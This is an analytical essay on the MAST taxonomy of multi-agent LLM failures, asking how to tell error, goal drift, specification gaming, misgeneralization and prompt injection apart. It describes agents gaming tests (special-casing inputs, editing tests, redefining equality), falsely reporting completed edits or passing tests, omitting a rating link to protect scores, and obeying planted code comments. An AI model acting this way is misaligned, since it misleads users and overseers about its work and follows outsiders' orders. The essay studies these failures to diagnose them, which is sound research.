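# Task and Role Disobedience Labels in Taxonomies of Multi-Agent LLM Failures

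## What can explain an agent that departs from its task or role?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers turn it into an *agent* by wrapping it in software that lets it act. The model reads its instructions and writes a reply, and the software carries out any commands in the reply, such as running a file or opening a page, then returns the results to the model for its next turn. In a *multi-agent system*, several agents, each with its own prompt, exchange messages to complete one task. Developers have tried these systems on tasks including software engineering, drug discovery and scientific simulation, often with poor results. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) reports failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven open-source systems.

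Researchers diagnose a failed run by reading its record and labeling what they see. The best-known set of labels, MAST, comes from the paper "Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" Two of MAST's fourteen labels are for an agent that disobeys the specification of its task or of its role. These labels describe what the agent did but don't identify the cause, which determines the remedy. An agent that never received an instruction needs a better message, but an agent that drops instructions whenever following them lowers its score may well drop the better message too.

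### A team of three agents

Suppose a user asks a small team of agents for a Python function, `is_prime`, that returns True for prime numbers and False for all others. In the same written request, she tells them not to import any libraries or change the test file.

Three agents share the job. The planner breaks it into steps, decides which agent acts next and declares the work finished. A component with these duties is called an *orchestrator*, and in some systems it is ordinary code that doesn't use a model. The programmer writes the function. The tester, a *verifier agent*, runs it and tells the planner whether to accept it. Each agent has a *role prompt* that sets out its duties and their limits. For example, the tester may run and criticise the code but may not rewrite it. The *trace* is the full record of the run, with every message, every tool call and its output, and the agents' reasoning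 if the software logs it. The *metric* is the measure used to score the run, in this case a set of ten unit tests. Each test is a short piece of code that calls the function with a known input and compares the output with the expected one.

The team is invented, but it resembles real ones. ChatDev, one of the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, has agents that play the chief executive and chief product officer of a software firm, and both ChatDev and a similar system, MetaGPT, include explicit verifiers. Many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiles, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. The tester's approval therefore doesn't guarantee good code, and for an agent whose work needs only that approval, it is in effect a second metric.

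One of the ten tests wrongly expects False for the number 7. The example of 7 comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark made by altering the tests of existing coding problems to contradict their written descriptions. An honest programmer agent reports the faulty test and accepts passing only the other nine.

### Three things that people call "the specification"

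The user teaches a beginners' class and wants code that her pupils can read. Her prompt defines the function and states the two constraints, but she forgot to mention readability. The tests check neither readability nor imports, and one of them gives a point for a wrong answer. Her intent, her prompt and the tests therefore set three different standards, and a solution can meet any one of them while failing the other two.

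The literature uses the word "specification" for more than one of these. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "task specification" broadly, to include the reward function and the training environment, so the term refers mostly to the metric. Zhong and colleagues use "specification" for the plain-language description, which the tests conflict with. Labels such as "disobey task specification" follow this second usage. A programmer agent that returns False for 7 has therefore satisfied the specification in the first sense but violated it in the second.

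*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave each test environment a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measured the behaviour the designers intended. This function was separate from the reward the agent received. For teams of language-model agents, the least confusing terminology makes a similar distinction. *Task specification* means the written instructions for the task, and *role specification* means the part of an agent's prompt that sets out its duties and their limits. The metric and the user's intent keep their own names.

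### Error, drift, gaming and injection

An *error* is a departure from the task caused by a lack of ability, information or memory, while the objective stays the same. For example, the programmer may write a loop that stops one step too early and so counts 9 as a prime. Or the planner may leave the ban on imports out of its summary for the programmer, who then imports Python's `math` library to compute a square root. In the second case, the programmer breaches the task specification without having seen the ban.

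*Goal drift* is a shift during a run from the objective the agent received to a different one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define it as a tendency to deviate over time from the goal in the agent's instructions. They restrict it to inference time, when people use a finished model and its weights no longer change. Their example is a coding agent with permission to modify certain files that gradually extends its work into forbidden directories. In the team, drift might begin with the tester repeatedly remarking that the function is slow, though nobody asked for speed and no test measures it. After a dozen rounds, the programmer treats speed as the aim and replaces its code with a call to a fast number-theory library. This breaks the ban on imports and leaves the pupils without an implementation to read, and it doesn't change the score.

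Arike and colleagues describe agents as having objectives without making claims about their inner lives. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a complex system as a rational agent with goals because doing so yields useful predictions. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio under an instruction such as minimising carbon emissions, while news items and emails put pressure on them to pursue profit. The researchers treated a change in what the agents bought as a change in objective. They measured this drift by comparing the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal with the share in a run without pressure.

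The line between error and drift is then partly a matter of judgement. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a version of the same simulation. Several of them recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell old holdings that worked against it. The paper counts this as drift because the prompt contained the requirement and the same models had recovered perfectly in other settings. That argument has some force, but success in one setting doesn't guarantee ability in another, and the failure could also be an error, since the objective seems intact. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini, which had strayed under a vaguer prompt, kept to its goal once the prompt made clear that existing holdings counted too. The paper leaves open whether the model had been uncertain about the goal or had interpreted the vague prompt to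 fit preferences it already had, and only the second looks like drift.

Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) splits it into two conditions that a researcher can check separately: the developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly on an evaluation function. In the team, the programmer sees the test for 7 fail and adds a line that returns False whenever the input is 7. All ten tests then pass. Zhong and colleagues call this special-casing. They also saw models edit the tests, redefine the equality operator so that every comparison was true, and count calls to a function so that it could return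 different outputs for the same input. Working in a team also lets the programmer game the tester with a confident summary, if the tester approves code on that basis.

The remaining possibility is an *injected instruction*, which is text from outside the team that the agent should treat as data but obeys as an order. Suppose the programmer agent opens an existing project file, finds a comment telling all AI assistants to use a certain number library, and complies. It is following an objective that someone outside the team wrote, and has neither forgotten its task nor gone after points.

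*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports a closely related experiment. Coding agents were given a constraint in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and the code contained planted comments that pushed against it. The mildest comments were friendly tips from a supposed colleague, while the most severe was a notice of mandatory privacy rules with a numbered list of orders. Saebo and colleagues classify the resulting violations as goal drift, but the nudges that Arike and colleagues used never directly instructed the agent to change its goal. It seems sensible to call it injection when the outside text gives an order and drift when it only applies pressure. Under that distinction, the experiment by Saebo and colleagues includes both. The distinction is harder to apply in a team, because the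 tester may read the planted comment and pass it on as its own advice, and the programmer's messages will then show only that it followed a colleague's advice.

In these examples, error, drift and injection each put an import statement in the finished code. Gaming would do the same if one test had a time limit too short for plain Python. A reader cannot identify the cause from the final file alone, and may struggle to do so even with the whole trace if the programmer gave no reasons.

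### A wrong goal from training

Besides drifting during a run, a model can start with the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a system receives correct feedback in training but still learns an unintended goal, which leads to good results in training and bad ones in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known example: an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to go to the end of the level, which had amounted to much the same thing in training.

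The definition Shah and colleagues propose excludes simple incompetence. In the new situation, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, in the sense that a little tuning would bring them out, while its behaviour fits some other goal. They illustrate the contrast with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and was penalised repeatedly. Their language-model example is closer to the programmer's case. They showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked dialogues about arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. Given "6 + 2",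 which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned the goal of asking the user at least one question.

The "training" here consisted of examples in the prompt, so the boundary with drift is less firm than the definitions suggest. Arike and colleagues offer tentative evidence that drift comes largely from agents matching patterns of behaviour in their own earlier messages. If that is right, a long run can give an agent the wrong goal in roughly the way that ten lopsided examples did. But drift appears in the trace as a change from earlier behaviour, while a goal from the model's original training is present from the first message and should turn up again in fresh runs.

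Goal misgeneralization can be an underlying cause of specification gaming, so it is not always a competing explanation. Suppose the programmer's model learned to code on problems where the tests and the descriptions always agreed. Implementing the description and making the tests pass then earned the same reward, and the model could have learned either goal. If it makes the faulty test for 7 pass, this is specification gaming by the behavioural definition, and its cause is a misgeneralized goal. If the tests in training had also been faulty, the same habit would have come from a flawed training signal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the two faults can occur together. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who had no access to the training of the commercial models they tested, could not determine how much of the gaming they observed came from exploits reinforced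 in training.

### When disobedience and gaming coincide

"Disobeying a specification" and "gaming a specification" are close to opposites when they refer to the same text, though they sound similar, because an agent that games a text still follows its literal wording.

Work games a metric when it scores well on the metric but doesn't give the user what she wants. It is disobedient when it doesn't comply with the prompt. If the prompt is itself the metric, work that games the metric complies with the prompt, so it can't also be disobedient. One of the cases that Krakovna and colleagues collected comes close to this. A robot's designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which met the stated objective, and it had no other instruction to break.

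When the prompt and the metric are separate texts, *M*, not-*P* and not-*U* can all hold at once, as they do for a programmer who special-cases 7. Zhong and colleagues told agents to prioritize the description over the tests, so any pass on an altered problem implies a breach of the prompt. The same combination occurs outside coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instructed a customer-service agent to give every customer a link for rating its performance, then measured how much more often it omitted the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. An agent that omits it more often for angry customers disobeys its instructions in order to protect its rating.

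The overlap is only partial, however. Suppose the user had asked for a comment on every line and an automatic grader counted the comments. A programmer agent that attached the word "code" to each line would get full marks without helping the pupils, but a disobedience label would not apply because the agent obeyed the prompt. An agent can also disobey its prompt without harming anyone, as when Saebo and colleagues ordered agents to write passwords into source code and some of them declined. Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent disobeyed, because the prompt contradicts itself. In the loosest of the prompts they compared, Zhong and colleagues asked for a function that both follows the description and passes all the tests. This is impossible on their altered problems, so an agent that follows either instruction disobeys the other.

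### What each cause predicts

The same line of code can have several causes, so we have to tell them apart by what the agent would do under other conditions, such as a different metric. If someone corrects the test for 7 but leaves the prompt unchanged, a programmer agent that was gaming the test no longer benefits from its special case and should drop it, while a faulty loop or a preference for speed should remain. This inference is weaker when the agent has drifted towards pursuing the score itself.

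Reminding the agent of the broken instruction is a less informative test. A reminder should fix an omission or a lapse of memory but not a lack of skill. It may also reduce gaming, even though the agent knew the instruction all along. Stricter wording at the outset cut GPT-5's rate of cheating from 92% to 1% on one of the sets that Zhong and colleagues built, and more emphatic statements of the goal reduced drift in every model that Arike and colleagues tested under pressure. A departure that stops after a reminder may therefore have had almost any of these causes, while one that continues is unlikely to be due to forgetfulness. If an injected instruction is the suspected cause, the effect of a reminder depends largely on which text the agent ranks higher, so deleting the outside text and running the task again is a cleaner test.

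More ability should reduce errors, except those that come from missing information. It may not reduce gaming, because a better algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, as Krakovna and colleagues argue. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models in their sample cheated less than an older one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about learned goals, noting that a system that understands its surroundings better acts less clumsily and may therefore pursue a wrong goal more effectively. More ability helps only partly with drift. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested mostly withstood pressure that had made an older one drift, but many inherited the drift when they had to continue a run that the older model had begun.

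| Cause | Does the behaviour follow the metric? | Does it persist after a reminder? | Does it vanish with more ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No, except by luck | No, if the agent lacked or forgot the instruction; yes, if it lacks the skill | Mostly, but a missing instruction stays missing |
| Goal drift | No, unless the new objective is the score | Often weakens | Less frequent, though still possible |
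| Specification gaming | Yes; it should change when the metric changes | In principle yes; in practice explicit wording can cut it sharply | No, and it may increase |
| Goal misgeneralization | Only if the learned goal is a high score | Probably, and it is present from the first message | No; the agent may pursue the wrong goal more competently |
| Injected instruction | No; it follows the outside text | Depends on which text the agent ranks higher | Uncertain |

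## What do MAST's disobedience, termination and verification labels mean?

Cemri and colleagues made the MAST labels without a list of causes to test, so most of the definitions describe something a reader can point to in the trace.

### From traces to labels

Their method was grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. Researchers who use it develop categories from the data instead of sorting the data into categories chosen beforehand.

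Cemri and colleagues began with theoretical sampling, picking cases that differ in ways likely to matter. They chose five systems with different purposes and structures. Two were MetaGPT and ChatDev. The third, HyperAgent, has a planner that directs other agents to search, edit and run code. The fourth was a team they built for AppWorld, a set of mock everyday services such as email and a music player. It had a specialist agent for each service and a supervisor over them. The fifth was AG2, a general toolkit, which they used for mathematics problems. They chose tasks within each system's normal range, often from the benchmarks on which its developers had reported results, and avoided artificially hard ones. This gave them about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each.

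In the next step, open coding, annotators from a group of six experts divided the traces into segments, attached a short description (a "code") wherever something went wrong, and kept notes. They compared each new code with the existing ones. For example, an annotator who saw the forbidden import in the prime-number team's trace might write "ignores a stated constraint". If she then found a program that takes its input in the wrong format, she would have to decide whether this was the same kind of failure or needed its own code. The annotators continued until further traces revealed nothing new, a point called theoretical saturation. They then grouped related codes into failure modes, and the failure modes into categories.

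To check whether the draft labels could be applied consistently, three annotators separately labeled the same five traces. They agreed poorly, so they rewrote definitions and split, merged, added and removed labels until they reached a consensus on all five. On two fresh sets of five traces, they agreed far more often. They also left out some failures, such as an agent repeating the same text, because a single model working alone does this too. By that reasoning, task disobedience is a doubtful inclusion, since a lone programmer agent could ignore the ban on imports just as easily.

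Cemri and colleagues labeled traces in bulk by prompting o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, with the definitions and some examples. People devised the labels by reading the 150 or so traces, but o1 applied most of the labels behind the first published percentages. The current version of the paper covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, after adding two general-purpose assistants, Magentic-One and OpenManus. It marks only 210 of those traces as human-annotated, so about 87% have labels from an LLM judge alone. The judge costs $1.80 a trace on average, which is cheap compared with an expert reader.

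The agents in these traces used GPT-4 series models (2023 and 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) and CodeLlama (2023). All of these models are more than eighteen months old, so the frequencies may not hold for teams built on newer ones.

### Fourteen labels in three categories

The version of MAST that Cemri and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 groups its fourteen labels into three categories: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. Each label has a number such as FM-1.1, where FM stands for "failure mode" and the first digit gives the category. Six of the labels need only a mention here: step repetition (FM-1.3), loss of conversation history (FM-1.4), conversation reset (FM-2.1), failure to ask for clarification (FM-2.2), information withholding (FM-2.4) and ignoring another agent's input (FM-2.5).

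Annotators decide whether a failure mode occurs anywhere in a trace, and one trace can have several. The label alone therefore doesn't identify the agent at fault. For example, if the planner doesn't tell the programmer about a ban on imports, the trace gets the label even though the programmer did everything the planner asked.

### Disobeying the task or the role

FM-1.1, *disobey task specification*, is a failure to follow a task's constraints or requirements, leading to a poorer or incorrect outcome. In Cemri and colleagues' example, a user asked ChatDev for a two-player chess game that accepts moves in classical notation, such as "Qd4" for moving the queen to d4. ChatDev wrote a game that takes the coordinates of the piece's starting square and destination. Even if such a program implemented the rules of chess correctly, it would fail the request because the user specified the input format.

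The same label also covers a chess program from MetaGPT. The programmer agent wrote rules for how pawns move, then left a comment to add the logic for the other pieces. It had left out most of a requirement, whereas ChatDev had met one in the wrong form.

FM-1.2, *disobey role specification*, means that an agent fails to keep to the responsibilities and limits of its assigned role, which may lead it to behave like another agent. In one phase of ChatDev, the chief product officer and chief executive agents work out what the customer wants. The product officer sometimes defined the product vision alone and made the final decisions, which Cemri and colleagues count as taking over the chief executive's role.

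The product officer departed from the hierarchy one would expect in a firm, but it is less clear whether it broke a written rule. The chief executive's original prompt described the chief executive as an active decision-maker but didn't give it final authority, and ChatDev lets either agent in a conversation mark the task as complete. The researchers added that authority only when they revised the prompt. They print several of ChatDev's role prompts but not the product officer's, so it may or may not have disobeyed its own instructions.

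A second example comes from HyperAgent, whose navigator agent finds relevant code. While working on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, the navigator also devised a possible fix, which its role didn't require, but it sent the planner only the code it had found. The annotators applied FM-1.2 even though the navigator had overstepped only in its own reasoning.

### Losing the task and contradicting the reasoning

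FM-2.3, *task derailment*, is a deviation from the intended objective or focus of a task, which may produce irrelevant or unproductive actions. One AG2 team had to work out how much a man spent when he took $10,000 to market and bought three goats at $500 each and two cows at $1,500 each. The assistant agent correctly found $4,500, but then calculated how much he had left and answered $5,500.

A useful rule of thumb is that an agent with FM-1.1 is still working on what the user asked for, while one with FM-2.3 has moved on to something else. But the definitions don't require this distinction, and reporting the wrong quantity also breaches the task's requirements. FM-2.3's category, inter-agent misalignment, is also an awkward fit here, because the assistant seems to have strayed from the task without any misunderstanding between agents.

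FM-2.6, *reasoning-action mismatch*, is a discrepancy between an agent's reasoning and its actions. In the prime-number team, the programmer might write that the user has forbidden imports, decide to use plain division, and then import `math` anyway. An annotator can spot the mismatch only if the software logs the agent's reasoning.

HyperAgent does log it. In a run on pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the navigator worked out how to fix pylint's handling of unrecognised options. It told the planner where the relevant code was but left out the fix, so the planner started looking for a solution the navigator already had. Cemri and colleagues label this FM-2.6. The navigator in the matplotlib run did much the same, but there they chose FM-1.2 and FM-2.4 (information withholding). All three labels are defensible. FM-1.2 faults the navigator for exceeding its role, FM-2.4 for keeping useful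 information to itself, and FM-2.6 for acting as though it hadn't reached its own conclusion. If it had sent the fix to the planner, a strict annotator could still have objected that proposing fixes wasn't its job.

### Stopping too late or too early

FM-1.5, *unaware of termination conditions*, applies when agents don't recognise or understand the criteria that should end their interaction, and so may continue needlessly. In one AG2 run, the problem asked about ribbon for gift bows but gave neither the length of the ribbon nor the size of the bows. The assistant correctly said it couldn't solve the problem without more information, but its partner told it to continue. The assistant repeated its explanation, and its partner sent the same message two more times. The identical wording suggests that the reply was scripted rather than a model's decision to continue.

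FM-3.1, *premature termination*, means ending a dialogue, interaction or task before the agents have exchanged all the necessary information or met the objectives. In the published example, HyperAgent's editor was working on the web framework Flask and reported that it had successfully modified a method. Another agent then ran a test and found that the method had not changed. This example fits the definition less obviously, since many readers would call it a false report of completion, and the label doesn't explain why the editor made the false report.

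MAST classifies stopping too late as a system design issue and stopping too early (FM-3.1) as a task verification issue. This third category was originally called "task verification and termination", which suited FM-3.1 better. The name was later shortened to "task verification", but FM-3.1 stayed in the category.

### Missing and mistaken checks

FM-3.2, *no or incomplete verification*, means that the agents omit some or all of the proper checking of their results, so errors may spread unnoticed. FM-3.3, *incorrect verification*, means that they fail to adequately validate or cross-check crucial information or decisions. These definitions overlap, because a partial check is also an inadequate one. The names suggest a clearer division, with FM-3.2 for a missing or partial check and FM-3.3 for a check that reaches the wrong verdict.

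Two arithmetic problems show the intended difference. In one, a pupil's nine quiz scores have a mean of 70, and the task is to find the one score the pupil has forgotten. The assistant counted ten quizzes and answered 130 instead of 60. Nobody rechecked the count, and the annotators chose FM-3.2. In the other, a painter has seven rooms left to paint at seven hours each. An agent that had answered 14 hours reviewed a colleague's answer of 49. It agreed with the colleague, rated its confidence in this feedback at 10 out of 10, and then submitted 14 as its final answer. This run is labelled FM-3.3, and also FM-2.5 because the agent ignored its colleague.

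Cemri and colleagues treat verification as the last line of defence and hold that poor specifications, poor design and inefficient communication also contribute to failures. They reject the argument that, because a perfect verifier would catch every mistake, every failed run can be put down to verification. Their view seems right, at least for anyone who wants to repair a system, because a tester can reject bad code without revealing why the programmer keeps writing it.

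Later users of the labels have changed their scope. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give an LLM judge a checklist of all fourteen labels with shorter definitions. They define FM-3.2 as shallow checking, such as confirming that something runs but not that it does what the user requested, and include false positives in FM-3.3. This separates the two labels more clearly. But they also instruct the judge to report FM-3.3 whenever an agent gives an answer without supporting tool output, so an invented answer counts as incorrect verification even if no agent tried to verify anything. Their judge reports only one failure mode per assessment, so a tally of its labels wouldn't be comparable with MAST's.

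### What the percentages count

Cemri and colleagues report how common each label is. The second version of their paper, from April 2025, has the same fourteen labels as the current one but draws on far fewer traces.

| Label | Second version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| FM-1.1 Disobey task specification | 10.98% | 11.8% |
| FM-1.2 Disobey role specification | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| FM-1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 9.82% | 12.4% |
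| FM-2.3 Task derailment | 7.15% | 7.4% |
| FM-2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.98% | 13.2% |
| FM-3.1 Premature termination | 7.82% | 6.2% |
| FM-3.2 No or incomplete verification | 6.82% | 8.2% |
| FM-3.3 Incorrect verification | 6.66% | 9.1% |

In each version, the figures for all fourteen labels add up to about 100%. Since one run can have several labels, these must be shares of the labels, not of the runs. The top row therefore doesn't show that agents disobeyed the task in about 12% of runs.

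A failure mode's share of the labels can be much smaller than the share of runs it affects. Cemri and colleagues also publish counts for 400 runs with open models, 100 for each pairing of model and framework. For ChatDev with Qwen2.5-Coder, FM-1.1 occurred in 35 of the 100 runs. The fourteen failure-mode counts for that pairing add up to 293, so FM-1.1 made up 12% of the labels. For MetaGPT with CodeLlama, it made up 16% of the labels and occurred in 94% of the runs.

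The pooled figure for role disobedience is only 1.5%, but the failure occurred in 45 of the 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama. That figure depends heavily on which systems and models are included. The pool of runs changed between the two versions of the paper, so the differences between them are hard to interpret. The share of role disobedience tripled and that of incorrect verification rose by more than a third, but neither rise is evidence that agents got worse.

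A label also doesn't mean that the run failed. Cemri and colleagues had the judge label ChatDev and MetaGPT runs without telling it which had succeeded. In ChatDev, FM-1.1 appeared in 20% of the successful runs and 25% of the failed ones. In MetaGPT, it was more common in successful runs (33.3%) than in failed ones (16.7%). This reversal may be due to chance, since the groups were probably very small. The percentages fit ten successful runs for ChatDev and twelve for MetaGPT. The verification labels were also common in successful runs, which is less surprising because a program can be correct even if nobody checked it properly.

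FM-1.5 appeared only in failed runs, and Cemri and colleagues call it one of the more "fatal" failure modes. However, the percentages are consistent with only two such runs in each framework. Their example of the label is also evidence against calling it fatal, because the assistant had already given the right answer to the ribbon problem when its partner told it to continue.

### One category under four names

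The category that contains both disobedience labels has had three names. It was "specification and system design failures" in the first version of the paper, from March 2025, "specification issues" in the second, and "system design issues" in the current one. Lu and Zhang list the category's five labels under "agent execution issues". The definition of FM-1.1 has hardly changed, but each heading suggests a different cause of the failure.

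"Specification issues" implies that whoever wrote the instructions was at fault. That fits a vague request but not the chess game, whose user had stated the notation she wanted. "System design issues" suggests a fault by the engineers who divided up the work and decided which agent could end a conversation. This reasonably describes the product officer's case, where ChatDev let either agent end the conversation. "Agent execution issues" places the fault with the agent itself, or the model behind it. The original name was the least tidy but perhaps the most accurate, since its description covered unclear task specifications and poorly defined roles as well as violations of constraints and failures to keep to roles.

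Cemri and colleagues support their emphasis on design by pointing out that an organisation of capable people can still fail badly if its structure is flawed. They draw on research into high-reliability organisations, which operate almost without failures. In 1989, Karlene Roberts and Denise Rousseau identified eight characteristics of such organisations. One is a strict hierarchy, which an agent violates when it oversteps its role. The analogy gives some reason to expect that structure matters in teams of agents too, but it can't show that structure caused an agent to overstep in a particular trace, because overstepping violates the hierarchy whatever its cause.

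Lu and Zhang use their heading only in the prompt for their judge and don't argue for it. Their system, MARS, rewinds a failed run to a suspected mistake, adds advice to the next agent's prompt and lets the team continue. In a test on 66 tasks, it finished with 20 solved when the judge had the MAST checklist and 17 when it did not. Repeated runs with the checklist solved between 18 and 20, so the benefit is probably real but small. The result doesn't support any particular heading, since the judge could use the definitions equally well under another name.

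The category's name matters more when someone quotes the totals. In the current version, the category accounts for about 44% of all labels. Readers would take that figure as a finding about badly designed systems under the heading Cemri and colleagues now use, but as a finding about badly behaved agents under Lu and Zhang's.

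## Can these labels separate a changed objective from metric gaming?

Suppose the tester in the prime-number team tells the planner "all tests pass" without having run any of them. The planner relies on the message and declares the work finished. An annotator can tell that the report was false because the trace contains no test command before the message.

Several MAST labels fit. The tester skipped a check, which is FM-3.2 (no or incomplete verification). If the code turns out to be faulty, many annotators would also add FM-3.3 (incorrect verification). The tester's role prompt required it to run the code, so FM-1.2 (disobey role specification) applies. The planner closed the task before the team had met its objectives, which is FM-3.1 (premature termination).

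The false report could be an error. Perhaps the programmer's last message ended with sample output from a successful test run, and the tester took it for real output. Cemri and colleagues print a trace of a very similar mistake, in which agents took example output as a sign that tests had passed. The false report could also be drift, if the tester now treats closing the job as its aim after a dozen rounds in which the planner kept asking when the job would be done. Or the tester could be gaming the planner's approval, because the planner accepts any message containing those three words and writing them takes less work than running the tests. The same four labels apply in every case, since their definitions don't mention reasons.

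The labels alone therefore cannot separate a changed objective from metric gaming, or either from a mistake. These causes differ in what the tester would do under other conditions, for example if the planner insisted on seeing the test log, but a label describes only the run that took place. Defining gaming by behaviour doesn't solve this problem. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use two conditions, an unintended action and a high score, and even the tester that misread a sample meets both. Their definition is reasonable for counting exploits, but it doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from cheating.

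However, a trace contains more information than its labels, and in some of the runs that Cemri and colleagues published, that information makes one cause much less likely than another.

### The editor that changed nothing

The closest real counterpart to the tester's message comes from the HyperAgent run on Flask, where the editor reported successfully changing a method that another agent then found unchanged. Cemri and colleagues labeled this FM-3.1. That label emphasizes that the editor stopped, which is less puzzling than why it claimed success.

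The edit command may have failed without an error message or changed a second copy of the file, and in either case the report would be an honest error. The editor may instead have issued no command and simply written the sentence that usually follows one. Gaming is possible if the planner needed only a report of success before moving on. Drift is harder to support because, with one false report, a reader has no earlier conduct to compare it with.

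The editor's tool log would settle part of the question. A command aimed at the wrong file would point to an error. If the log contains no command, the editor either invented the edit or exploited the planner's failure to check, and its report would probably read the same in either case. Distinguishing the two would require rerunning the task with a planner that demands a listing of the changed lines. An editor that had been exploiting the missing check should then start making real edits or forging listings.

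The fault may even lie outside the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a fault in runs of Magentic-One, one of the general-purpose assistants in the MAST data. The model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator, and the script that ran the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 25 runs that ended this way, annotators had already blamed the orchestrator 4 times and another agent 21 times, usually the one that browses the web. Neither drift nor gaming can explain these answers, because no agent gave them.

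Such mistakes are easy to make because a failure often becomes visible somewhere other than where it began, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes. The survey adds that most failure attribution methods still assume a single cause with a single effect. In the Flask run, a tool that failed silently and a planner that never checked could both have contributed.

### Two programs that broke the request

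Cemri and colleagues gave the MetaGPT chess program two labels: FM-1.1 (disobey task specification) because it had rules for pawns and only a placeholder comment for the other pieces, and FM-3.3 because its tests omitted most of the rules too. Together, these failures could be a sign of metric gaming, since a team that writes little code and tests only that code will pass its own tests, and can finish with little work if passing them ends the job.

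An oversight could explain this just as well. A tester that reads the code to decide what to test will write tests only for pawns, because the code contains nothing else to test. The programmer may have meant to return to the placeholder but never did. The comment also openly marks the logic as missing, which would be odd for an agent trying to pass off unfinished work as complete, although an agent can game a metric without hiding anything.

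If the agents wrote the tests before the code, the tester can't have copied the gap from the programmer. Asking the same model for the knight's moves alone would show whether it had the skill. Replacing the team's tests with a fixed set that covers every piece wouldn't settle whether the programmer was gaming the metric, because an honest programmer could also learn from failing tests which rules it forgot. To hold that information constant, the comparison needs two prompts that both list every missing rule, only one of which says that the tests cover those rules. A programmer that completes the game only when told about the tests is responding to the score.

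A single label such as FM-3.3 can cover failures with several different causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assigns MAST labels to each run, 2.9 on average, and also records the failure's origin, meaning the phase of the run and the part of the system where the error entered. Each of the frequent labels covered between 4 and 11 combinations of phase and part. FM-3.3 covered five kinds of origin, including a verifier that approves an invented fact, one that repeats a wrong decision because it works from the same inputs, and one that checks a solution to the wrong task after a garbled handover. A chess tester that takes its cases from unfinished code would be similar to the second of these verifiers.

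This is the most direct evidence that a MAST label doesn't identify the cause of a failure. It probably understates the problem, because an origin is a place in the run, and two agents can go wrong at the same place for different reasons. For example, a verifier may approve an invented fact because it checked carelessly or because the other agents reward approval.

ChatDev's Wordle program is more informative than the chess program because the researchers asked for it twice. In Wordle, players guess a five-letter word that changes every day. The first prompt asked for a standard version, and ChatDev wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. The second prompt explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank, but ChatDev's next program still had one, along with some new errors, so a vague request can't explain the result.

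Cemri and colleagues blame the way ChatDev interprets specifications. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain what happened to the ban. An agent may have dropped it between the user's prompt and the programmer. Or the programmer may have read it and had no good way to comply, since a program that stores no words must get them from somewhere else, such as an online dictionary. Metric gaming would require a metric that a fixed list improves. One candidate is a reviewer agent's check that covers only whether the program runs, because a stored list works without a network connection. Drift would require an early draft that complied with the ban and a later one that violated it.

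Much of the evidence here is in the trace, where a reader can search the programmer's incoming messages for the ban and compare successive drafts of the program. If the programmer did receive the ban, the next step is to give the team a working source of words and run the task again. If the programmer still stores a list, it has probably not made a simple error, and varying what the reviewer checks would then be worthwhile.

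### Is task derailment a drift label?

Among the MAST labels, FM-2.3 (task derailment) comes closest to goal drift in its wording, since its definition mentions deviation from the intended objective of a task. The published example also fits the sequence of goal drift, because the AG2 assistant first found what the man spent on goats and cows, then calculated and submitted what he had left.

Still, switching questions within a few lines of arithmetic is weak evidence that the assistant adopted a new objective. School problems that begin with a sum of money very often ask how much is left, and the assistant may have mistaken this problem for one of those. Gaming is the least likely cause, at least if the metric is the benchmark's answer key, because answering with the remainder earns no credit. This is one of the few cases where the trace and the metric together nearly rule out a cause.

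Repeated runs would help to separate the remaining explanations. If the assistant usually answers correctly, the published run was a slip. If it reports the remainder whenever a problem opens with a starting sum, but answers other problems correctly, it has a habit learned in training, which is closer to goal misgeneralization than to drift. Restating the question just before the final answer is another easy check, though a correct answer after the reminder would fit either drift or forgetfulness.

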